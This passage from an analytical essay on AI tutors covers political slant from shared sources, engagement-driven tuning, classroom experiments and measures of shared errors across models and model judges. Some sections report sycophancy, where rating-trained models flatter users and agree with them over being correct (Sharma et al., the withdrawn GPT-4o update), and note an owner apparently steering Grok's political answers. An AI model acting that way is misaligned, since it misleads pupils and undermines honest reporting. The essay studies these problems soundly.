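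The best evidence on what a shared source can do over several years comes from textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new senior high school curriculum, including new politics textbooks that the government intended to shape pupils' views. Davide Cantoni and co-authors studied the change in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Because provinces switched in different years, pupils of the same age used old books in one province and new ones in another. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared the change between year groups in provinces that had switched with the change in provinces that hadn't. In its simplest form, with y as the average score on an attitude, the estimated effect is

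$$(y_{\text{later}}-y_{\text{earlier}})_{\text{switched}}-(y_{\text{later}}-y_{\text{earlier}})_{\text{not yet switched}}$$

Subtracting the second change removes the effects of nationwide events, such as a scandal or an economic boom. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, were more likely to see China as democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were a fraction of a standard deviation and were still measurable at university. The government had also wanted to influence views on the environment and on ethnic minorities, but the reform did not change them.

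The students came from the country's most selective university, and the new material also appeared in entrance exams, so they had strong reasons to learn it. A chatbot lacks that support from exams but, unlike a textbook, it can answer a pupil's objections.

### A small push in one direction

Defenders of AI tutors can reasonably argue that a chatbot that presents both sides most of the time may well be more balanced than many teachers, and that pupils are also influenced by parents, friends, teachers and the internet. The Chinese students had most of these other influences too, but the textbooks still changed their views.

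How AI tutors compare with teachers depends on whether one wants to protect the balance of opinion in each class or in the country as a whole. Suppose pupils are evenly split on a question, their opinions follow a normal distribution, and a source moves everyone's opinion by δ standard deviations in the same direction. The share who end up on the favoured side is Φ(δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A tutor that moves everyone by 0.1 turns an even split into 54% against 46%. If teachers replace the tutor and each push five times as hard, half of them in each direction, support for one side rises to 69% in half the classes and falls to 31% in the other half, but stays at 50% in the country as a whole.

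| Who teaches | Share on the favoured side, by class | Share in the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tutor, push of 0.1 | 54% | 54% |
| Teachers, push of 0.5, evenly divided | 69% or 31% | 50% |
| Teachers, push of 0.5, divided 60 to 40 | 69% or 31% | 54% |

A tutor can therefore be far more balanced than any of the teachers it replaces and still move the country's opinion more. For an individual pupil, the tutor is the fairer source in all three cases. Teachers as a profession may also lean one way, which limits the argument against the tutor. In the last row, 60% of these strongly partisan teachers push in the same direction, and their overall effect is about the same as the tutor's.

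### Who sets a national tutor's line

Most of the slant described so far may be accidental, but a model's owner can also add some on purpose. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, links Grok's positions to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own politics. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, which The Decoder takes as a sign of deliberate intervention. El Salvador has agreed to put Grok in its public schools, which would bring any slant its owner has added into classrooms.

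Owners don't have full control over a model's views, however. Grok still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than it gave only right-leaning ones. So did Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "Christian values and conservative principles." Changing a model's answers on a few topics seems easier than changing its whole outlook, but a few topics may be enough to influence what students learn from a history curriculum.

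Governments can apply pressure without running a tutor. President Trump's order against "woke AI" requires chatbots from companies that do business with the US government to be free from political bias. But it defines bias partly by the government's position on contested issues such as diversity programmes, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington.

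Control over a tutor is also harder to see than control over a textbook. Cantoni and his co-authors could compare the old and new Chinese textbooks. A ministry or company can rewrite a tutor's instructions overnight, and nobody can make the same comparison unless someone has saved the earlier answers. In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present opposing views in a balanced way. A head teacher can check a worksheet against that rule, but can hardly check a few thousand private conversations.

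### A tutor for every family's views

If the problem is that every student gets the same view, a provider could let each family choose the view its tutor takes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that ChatGPT's default should be as neutral as possible, but that users should be able to personalise it because people disagree about what neutral means. A religious family could then have a tutor that starts from its faith, and a secular family could have one that doesn't. But children in the same classroom might then learn different accounts of Hiroshima, each from a tutor that never presented the other side's case well.

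Chatbots already tailor their answers slightly to a user's politics, even though nobody chose this. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 160 Americans who put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with and without memory of past conversations. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, so the difference lay in what the answers emphasised. If both parties' supporters get a shift of that size, the gap between their answers widens by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. The study didn't test whether anyone's opinion changed.

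Users may not want a partisan tutor. Schaul reports that when researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed chatbot answers to 10,000 Americans, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. But they were judging answers for themselves. Parents choosing a tutor for their children may care more about passing on their beliefs, and a company that sells to parents has a reason to offer tutors that help them do so.

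## Whether tutors are tuned for use or for learning

A company can please parents with a tutor that shares their politics, and many pupils with a maths tutor that gives them the answer. Some critics therefore worry less about the number of tutors than about what their makers tune them to achieve. They argue that one tutor designed to teach would serve pupils better than five independent ones designed to keep pupils coming back.

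Their argument holds even if everyone building the tutor wants pupils to learn. The tutor will still drift towards what pupils like, because the provider can measure that sooner and more often. A provider knows within seconds whether a pupil pressed the thumbs-up button and within a day or two whether the pupil returned. It finds out whether the pupil can divide by a fraction only if someone sets an unaided test, which is usually a school exam months later whose results the provider never sees. A team that revises its tutor every fortnight can compare versions by return visits 26 times a year, but by end-of-term tests only two or three times.

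The harm depends on how closely the things pupils like match the things that teach them. Suppose a team tries n versions of a tutor and keeps the one with the most return visits. Write r for the correlation between a version's return visits and how much it teaches, and σ for the standard deviation of the amount taught. If both follow normal distributions, the version the team keeps will teach more than a typical version by an average of

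$$r\,m_n\,\sigma$$

Here m is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 versions. If r is 0.3, the version chosen for return visits teaches 0.56σ more than a typical one, whereas choosing by learning would have gained 1.87σ. If r is −0.3, the chosen version teaches 0.56σ less than a typical one, and testing 1,000 versions increases the shortfall to 0.97σ. No one seems to have measured r for AI tutors, but several experiments give some idea of when it is positive.

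### How ratings reward flattery and ready answers

Training on ratings can make a tutor flatter pupils in much the same way as it makes exercises more typical. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second program learns to give answers scores that predict those choices. If two answers have scores a and b, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

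Suppose a pupil writes that 52 − 38 is 26 and asks a tutor to check it. One reply praises the method, and the other tells the pupil to recheck the ones column. If agreeing with the pupil adds 0.4 to a reply's score, the flattering reply will win 60% of comparisons with a reply that is otherwise as good. The score doesn't show whether raters liked the maths or the praise, so training on it rewards both. Pupils with homework due in the morning also rate a finished solution higher, and they do so weeks before the exam that might change their minds.

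Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. It explained in May that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Small trials with users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

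That episode involved a general chatbot, and OpenAI acted quickly because users complained in public. Pupils are less likely to complain that a tutor agrees with them too often. Most students in the flattering-chatbot experiment didn't notice the flattery.

### What the companies count

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it didn't want to hold people's attention and cared more about whether they had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also said it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are a sensible measure for tasks like writing a cover letter, but they can mislead when the goal is learning, because a pupil who has only copied the answers to fractions problems is more likely to need the tutor again than one who has mastered fractions.

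Duolingo targeted use more explicitly. Jorge Mazal, its former chief product officer, wrote in 2023 that the company had focused on getting current users to come back each day because it had found through modelling that this did most to increase daily use. Leaderboards, reminders and streaks (counts of consecutive days of practice) helped to multiply the number of daily users by 4.5 in four years. These figures don't measure how much of a language anyone learned, though people have to use the app to learn from it.

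According to Microsoft's (2025) review of research on AI and learning, industry first explored language models mainly for productivity gains, while educators have other priorities, such as critical thinking. A pupil who gets a finished essay in ten seconds saves time, as an office worker does with a report, but misses the practice of writing the essay. Study modes are meant to prevent this, but when OpenAI launched one in July 2025, students could switch it off at any point in a conversation.

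### How much help to give

Researchers faced the same problem with rule-based tutors. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on Carnegie Mellon's Cognitive Tutors, called it the assistance dilemma in 2007. A tutor has to give pupils enough help that they don't get stuck, but not so much that it does the thinking for them.

A simple model shows why the right amount differs between pupils. Let s be a pupil's chance of solving a step alone and h the share of the thinking that the tutor does, from 0 to 1. Suppose that help raises the chance of success in proportion, and that pupils learn only from the part of a solved step that they worked out themselves. Learning is then

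$$L=(1-h)\,\bigl[s+(1-s)h\bigr]$$

A pupil who can solve 20% of steps alone learns most when the tutor's level of help, h, is 0.375, which leads the pupil to get half the steps right. If the tutor does everything, the pupil gets every step right but learns nothing. A pupil who can already solve half the steps alone learns most without help. Real learning is more complicated, since people also learn from worked examples and failed attempts. But a company that counts correct answers or thumbs-up clicks would be tempted to set h close to 1 for both pupils.

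Pupils also find ways to get more help than the designers intended. Many older tutors gave a series of increasingly specific hints that ended with the answer, and some pupils clicked straight through to the last one. Others tried every possible answer until the program accepted one. Ryan Baker and colleagues called this gaming the system. In the Cognitive Tutor classes they observed for a 2004 study, pupils spent only about 3% of the time gaming. But those who often gamed scored much lower on a later test than classmates who had started with similar knowledge, and no other kind of off-task behaviour was nearly as strongly linked to poor results. Motivation may explain part of the link with gaming, since pupils who dislike maths have more reason to game. Pupils using a general chatbot can just ask for the answer.

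### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known early experiment took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided nearly a thousand pupils into three groups for maths practice. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only a textbook and notes. Both AI tutors ran on GPT-4.

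| Compared with the textbook group | Practice grades, with AI | Exam grades, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | about the same |

The groups ranked differently in practice than on the exam. A company that judged its tutor by practice results would have considered GPT Base a success, even though its users would have done better on the exam with a textbook. GPT Tutor, the version that gave hints, largely removed the harm, but its 127% advantage in practice didn't lead to any advantage on the exam. The hints may not fully explain the reduction in harm, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input.

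Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. If such pupils rate a tutor by how much they think it taught them, their ratings will have the same bias.

Similar figures come from ALEKS, a maths program that many American colleges use to place new students in courses. Students can practise in ALEKS and then retake the placement test. According to FutureEd, students got more word problems right in unsupervised practice after ChatGPT appeared, but their success on the same kinds of problems in supervised tests fell from about 80% to 60%. They spent as long on those problems in the tests as earlier students had, so they hadn't simply stopped trying. Students may have changed in other ways over that time, but weaker students would probably have done worse in practice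 too.

The first edition of the 2026 review by Stanford's AI Hub for Education found the same split across a wider range of tasks. Students did better at maths practice, programming projects and writing while they had access to AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. Tools that guided students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots. None of the strong causal studies in that edition measured effects on American school pupils, and much of the wider research used adults or single short sessions.

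### Tutors that step in after a mistake

Newer experiments suggest that a tutor can make people do the work without putting them off. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 American adults to write equations for fences, such as one around a yard with a ten-foot gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a prewritten explanation, and a third got an additional explanation of their own error. The fourth group chatted with a model that asked questions until they found the equation themselves or reached a limit on replies.

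The people who had to answer questions corrected 131 of their 206 errors in the chat. On harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups that only read explanations. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, although it took 13.3 minutes instead of about 7. The researchers had predicted that the questions wouldn't improve learning, so they are unlikely to have designed the study to produce this result.

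The result only just reached statistical significance, and the advantage didn't extend to two other test questions that required related skills. The test followed immediately, and nobody knows how the other groups would have done with six more minutes of practice. Paid adults may also put up with questions that a tired fourteen-year-old would skip.

The experiment gives mixed evidence for the argument about ratings. People preferred the questions to reading explanations and learned more from them, which suggests a positive r. But the three groups that received some form of explanation, including the one with the chat, rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation, even though their test scores weren't reliably higher. A company that relied on ratings would have been right to add the questions, but might also have paid for personalised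 explanations that taught no more than the prewritten ones.

A larger experiment in Tennessee shows that measures of progress can mislead too. Oreopoulos and colleagues had more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 practise maths for one class period on NUMI, a platform built for the study. Half had an AI tutor that offered first steps and talked them through mistakes, while the others saw a worked solution after each wrong answer. Separately, half had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This mastery rule discourages gaming, because a pupil who gets one answer from the tutor still has to solve the next question. All were due to take a short test about a week later.

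| Change to the lesson | Questions completed in the first exercise | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery rule, without AI | 4.6 more | No clear gain |
| AI tutor, with the mastery rule | 2.9 fewer | About 3 points higher on that material |

The mastery rule alone raised the share of pupils who got three answers right in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but pupils remembered no more a week later. Some may have guessed their way to three right answers or got used to the type of question. The AI tutor slowed pupils down but helped them recover from a mistake in fewer attempts. With the mastery rule, the tutor produced only a marginally significant gain on the later test, and without the rule it produced no clear gain. A company that counted completed questions would have dropped the AI tutor, even though it was the only change that showed any sign of lasting benefit.

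### AI use and scores in PISA 2025

Much larger sets of school data can show whether pupils who use AI more also score higher, but not whether AI is the reason. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked 15-year-olds in its 2025 PISA tests how they used chatbots for schoolwork. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that pupils who didn't use AI for specific tasks such as summarising, drafting or research scored around 20 points higher in science than those who did, a gap the OECD equates to about a year of schooling.

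The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* compares the scores of pupils who use AI "to help me learn" with those of non-users, adjusting for family background. Weekly users scored about the same as non-users, while daily and occasional users scored lower. If return visits were a good measure of learning, the daily users should have scored highest.

But none of this shows how AI affected anyone's score. A pupil who struggles to write has more reason to ask AI for a draft, so low scores may lead to AI use instead of the reverse. Wealth probably doesn't explain why non-users score higher, because they tend to come from poorer families. The OECD warns that the figures may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it.

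The OECD (2026) reported that frequent users who had been taught to judge AI-generated information tended to do better than those who hadn't. But advantaged pupils are more likely to have had such lessons, and once the OECD accounted for pupils' and schools' backgrounds, the lessons were no longer associated with higher science scores on average.

### Tutors that pupils ignore

Defenders of engagement rightly reply that pupils learn nothing from a tutor they don't use. Khanmigo is the clearest example, because Khan Academy designed it to ask questions and withhold answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Within each school, they randomly chose grades whose struggling pupils would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets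 and other software.

Nearly all the pupils (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil sent it nothing on two thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Lack of access can't explain how little the pupils used the tutor, because it was free, the sessions were compulsory and a teacher was in the room.

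The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That is about the gain one would expect from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, based on earlier research, and far below the 0.32 that Asher and colleagues cite for human tutoring. The practice alone could account for the gain, though Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out that Khanmigo contributed. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students. In January 2026 they made it open automatically, and they later redesigned the service so that Khanmigo takes part throughout practice.

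That redesign is an attempt to increase engagement, and few critics would object to it, but more use doesn't guarantee more learning. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports the two trials behind NSSA's figures on pupils who barely opened their AI tutor. Some of the primary school pupils had an adult whose job was to keep them working with it. These pupils used the tutor for one to four more minutes a week, but their reading scores didn't improve. According to LA School Report, the programme expected two half-hour sessions a week, so the total use may have been too small to matter.

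Some pupils also have good reasons to leave. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a girl in New Mexico who stumbled over the word "usually" while reading aloud. Amira, the AI reading tutor, had her spend time defining the word, although her mother said she knew what it meant and had only failed to sound it out. Pupils may return less often because a tutor misjudges what they need, and in that case better teaching would improve both use and learning.

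There is some evidence that a tutor can attract pupils without handing over answers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that an Arizona district offered to 6,000 middle school pupils. Teachers set the problems, and pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish or six other languages. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. They may have been keener on maths to begin with, which could explain some or all of the difference. Still, regular use by half the pupils is unusual. Researchers speak of a "five-percent problem" because often only about 5% of pupils use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Goblins had the same problem by a stricter standard,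 since only 6% of pupils used it for half an hour a week.

In the second study that Barshay describes, the University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Of 30 professors, 15 chosen at random added it to their courses, where engagement and grades both suffered. So a less engaging product doesn't necessarily teach more, and in this trial, low engagement would have been a correct warning about the assistant's effect on grades.

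### Three tutors and three ways to choose

Both sides are right about part of the problem, because what a tutor adds for a whole group of pupils depends on use and teaching together:

$$\text{average gain}=\text{share who keep using it}\times\text{gain per regular user}$$

Suppose a school can choose among three tutors, and pupils who stop using a tutor gain nothing from it. The gain is the difference between pupils' scores on an unaided test and what they would have scored without a tutor.

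| Tutor | Pupils who keep using it | Gain per regular user | Average gain over all pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| B | 55% | 13 points | 7.2 points |
| C | 20% | 15 points | 3.0 points |

Tutor B teaches the whole group about twice as much as either tutor A or tutor C, but a provider that counts return visits picks A, and a researcher who reports only the gain among regular users picks C.

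The second mistake is as tempting for a company as the first. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from the Tennessee trial. This is the estimated gain for pupils who took part for the whole of the second, more successful year. Using this figure can be fair, since the lower averages include pupils who left the remedial sessions because their maths had improved. But it covers the whole programme, including exercises, so a school that read it as the value of talking to Khanmigo would overrate the AI tutor.

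The gain per regular user is also hard to measure. If the 20% who stay with tutor C are the keenest pupils and would have gained 6 of their 15 points anyway, the tutor added only 9 points for each of them, and its average across all pupils falls from 3 points to 1.8. Comparing all pupils who were offered a tutor with similar pupils who weren't avoids crediting the tutor with those 6 points, because it also counts the pupils who gave up.

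The formula also implies that more engagement does more harm when a tutor lowers its users' scores. Tutor A's gain per user is small but positive, so more use of it helps. But GPT Base lowered exam grades in the Turkish school. If tutor A lowered its regular users' scores by 5 points instead of raising them by 5, the average loss would be 3.5 points per pupil, and a higher return rate would increase that loss.

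### When every student gets the same objective

If one school picks tutor A, its pupils miss out on 3.65 points on average, but the school may discover the mistake by comparing its results with those of a neighbouring school that uses tutor B. If a whole country picks tutor A, every school misses out on the same 3.65 points, and the ministry has no results from tutor B for comparison. National scores may even rise, since tutor A is better than nothing. If schools split evenly among the three tutors, the average gain would be only 4.55 points, well below what tutor B could achieve alone. But that is still more than the country would gain by choosing only A or C, and someone could find out from the results that B was better.

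A shared tutor lets its provider run large trials, but these help only if the provider chooses versions by how much pupils learn. If it chooses by how often pupils return, and pupils like the versions that teach less, the extra testing makes the tutor worse at teaching.

Competition between providers doesn't reliably lead them to tune tutors for learning rather than use. When pupils choose their own tutor, they can leave one that withholds answers for one that gives them. If a school chooses a single tutor, its provider is under less pressure to please pupils, at least until they open another chatbot at home. If a country signed contracts with five companies that all judged their tutors by return visits, the tutors might make different mistakes about chemistry, but each company would have the same reason to let its tutor do the homework.

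## How to measure the risk across a whole student population

A ministry that tests five tutors before signing contracts can still miss what they have in common, because tests usually score one tutor at a time. Two tutors that each score 90% on the same 1,000 questions could get the same 100 wrong or an entirely different 100. A pupil who asks both always gets at least one right answer if the errors are on different questions, but if they are on the same ones, the second tutor never corrects the first.

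Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, rated how well four tutors' replies suited a learner's level. The scores ranged only from 0.557 to 0.638, but they don't show whether the tutors were weak on the same lessons or different ones. Finding out requires keeping every tutor's answer to every question and comparing them. The main tutoring evaluations mostly report an average for each model instead.

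### What tutoring evaluations score

Google's *LearnLM* (2024) rates the teaching quality of AI tutors. Educators played learners in 49 scenarios, each time with one model and then another. Other experts read the transcripts and answered 29 questions about each tutor on a seven-point scale, such as whether it made the learner think. These experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it was based on. The educators who had played the learners had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or that Gemini model. In Google's *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), experts again ranked Google's model first for supporting learning goals, while the educators playing students ranked it level with ChatGPT. The LearnLM team acknowledges that it is unclear how well such ratings translate into learning.

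*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) replaces general ratings with a checklist for each task. Experts wrote 1,490 examples in six science and mathematics subjects, and 15,220 criteria that a reply either passes or fails. A reply's score drops sharply if, for instance, it gives away the answer when the student needed a hint. The top two scores on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard, which doesn't yet include the newest models, are 68.6% and 56.6%.

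To keep the test hard, TutorBench includes only examples on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. This selection guarantees joint failure, so the benchmark is unsuitable for estimating how often tutors fail together on ordinary schoolwork. But with pass or fail results for every model on every criterion, rather than averages, researchers could still count how often models fail the same criteria, at least among models that weren't used in the selection.

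Other benchmarks test different skills but have the same gap. *MathTutorBench* (2025) scores mathematical expertise, understanding of the student and teaching, and finds trade-offs among them. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) scores mathematics dialogues against six teaching principles. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) takes its criteria from documented cases of pupils with challenging behaviour. Some tests also have too few questions to compare tutors' errors. *CSTutorBench* (2026) has 17 questions, so a tutor with a 10% failure rate would fail about two.

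Few studies of AI tutors measure learning. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, audited 88 studies of language-model tutors. Of these, 76 had at least some evidence of teaching quality, 10 measured what people learned, and one tested learning after a delay or on new kinds of material. Many of the others never set out to measure learning, so these counts aren't failure rates. The audit recorded seven features of each study, but none concerns whether different tutors fail on the same things.

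The GRE experiment by Northcutt and colleagues comes closer, because it compared 13 AI tutors on the same tests. The researchers checked transcripts for six teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain something or letting them try before showing a solution. The tutors' scores clustered by company, with no overlap between model families. A school that adds a second model from the same company may therefore get much the same teaching style. The measure is crude because it favours wordy tutors and averages the six behaviours.

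Northcutt and colleagues have also released their data. If it includes each person's test answers, anyone could check whether two students with the same tutor chose the same wrong answer more often than two students with different tutors. The study assigned tutors at random, so a difference would be good evidence that tutors pass on shared errors, although only over an hour.

### The shared-error rate

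A measure for a whole population has to combine how tutors err with how many students use them. The shared-error rate is the chance that two random students who both got a wrong answer to the same question got the same wrong answer. Write m for a tutor's share of all the questions students ask. For tutors i and j, write d for the chance that both are wrong on a question, and a for the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. The shared-error rate is

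$$S=\frac{\sum_{i,j}m_i\,m_j\,d_{ij}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}m_i\,m_j\,d_{ij}}$$

The sums include pairs of students who use the same tutor, though even they may get different wrong answers.

As an invented example, suppose three tutors answer 60%, 25% and 15% of students' questions. Two students who are both wrong got the same wrong answer 90% of the time if they used the same tutor and 60% of the time if they used different ones. Assume also that all the tutors have equal error rates and that every pair of students is equally likely to be wrong together, so that d cancels out. Two random students use the same tutor with probability 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445, which gives

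$$S=0.445\times0.9+0.555\times0.6\approx0.73$$

| Tutors in use | Two students have the same tutor | Rate if different tutors agree 60% of the time | Rate if different tutors agree 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Three, with 60%, 25% and 15% | 44.5% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Three equal | 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ten equal | 10% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

If students were split equally among ten tutors, the rate would still be 0.63, and adding more tutors could not bring it below 0.60 while different models agree that often. Halving the agreement between the three existing tutors would lower the rate more than replacing them with ten equally used ones.

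The assumption that d cancels makes extra brands look less useful than they are, because two students with the same tutor are more likely to both be wrong. Suppose each tutor is wrong on 5% of questions, and that two students are both wrong on 4% of questions if they share a tutor and on 2% if they don't. Moving from the three unequal tutors to ten equal ones lowers the shared-error rate from 0.78 to 0.65, but the share of all questions on which two random students get the same wrong answer falls by more than a third, from 2.3% to 1.4%. A ministry should publish both figures along with the tutors' error rates, because a tutor that is often wrong can still have a low shared-error rate if it gives each pupil a different wrong answer.

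### How many independent sources ten tutors amount to

Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent tutors would provide as much information as the ones in use. If n tutors are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation r, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This follows from the earlier formula for averaging noisy scores. The average of n correlated scores is as noisy as the average of this smaller number of independent ones. Ten tutors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent tutors. With more tutors at the same correlation, the number approaches 1/r, which is 2 here, but never reaches it.

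The formula gives every tutor equal weight, which overstates variety when most students use one of them. If h is the chance that two random students have the same tutor, weighting by use gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the three tutors with shares of 60%, 25% and 15% count as about 1.4.

The correlation r measures whether tutors are wrong on the same questions, while the 60% agreement in the earlier example measures whether they then give the same wrong answer. The effective number describes averages and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

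### When models grade the answers

People can't read every answer in a test of this size, so researchers often have another language model grade them. This can hide the shared errors that a population test should find. Suppose two tutors each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. They give the same false answer to 60 of these, and their other 40 errors are different. If the judge model accepts the 60 shared falsehoods and grades everything else correctly, researchers will measure an error rate of 4% for each tutor instead of 10%, and will find no shared errors.

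Adding judges helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

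Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis treated every judge's vote as independent evidence. A company comparing two versions of its tutor could make the same mistake. It can avoid this by counting each question once, however many judges grade it.

A more independent panel can be less accurate. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of three strong judges was more accurate than that of all eleven. The measured correlation can also be misleading. In an artificial test, the researchers altered the answer key so that a subgroup of judges with a similar bias was wrong more often. Majority decisions became less reliable, yet the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to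 6.0.

TutorBench's judge, a Claude model, agrees with human experts about as often as they agree with one another. It also checks replies against criteria that experts wrote, which leaves less room for its own errors to affect the grades. But average agreement doesn't show whether the judge's remaining mistakes are ones the tutors share. Training a special grader may not help. The one in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* was trained partly on a leading model's labels, so it may repeat that model's mistakes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that common precautions, such as using several judges or reversing the order of the answers, don't remove biases that all judges share.

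Teachers therefore need to check some answers that the tutors and the judge all agree on, as well as the disputed ones. If they check 300 randomly chosen agreed answers and find no errors, the true error rate among such answers is probably below 1%.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a way to prove that some shared errors exist even when nobody has marked the answers. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one and so share an error.

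If two models both accept two claims that contradict each other, they share at least one error. The share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the models' shared errors. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself.

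The check is likely to miss a well-learned misconception. If every tutor has learned the same false account of lift, each will accept it and reject the opposite claim, so they will all look consistent. The check also fails if both claims in a pair are true, which is an easy mistake to make when writing pairs about history.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on several collections of claims. On three collections, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The check could prove only that 2% to 11% were false. Current tutors should do better than these models, which had to answer without reasoning first.

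They also asked whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Accuracy matters as well as independence. Under the formula, if two models are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both error rates to 8% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 has about the same effect.

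To find which agreed claims are false, the researchers used probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Claims on which the probes were least confident were more often false. In one test, reviewing the most doubtful tenth of claims found errors in 23% of them, compared with 10% in a random sample. However, detectors trained on some collections did much worse on new ones. Schools also can't inspect ChatGPT's internal activity, so for now this method is more useful to developers.

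### Which differences matter

For exercises and disputed questions, sameness isn't always a fault. Every tutor should give the same boiling point for water, but a general similarity score would count that as evidence of monoculture. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts requests into eight types and defines which differences count for each. The table adds school examples.

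| Type of request | School example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name a prime number above 20 | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a die for our game | Another outcome |
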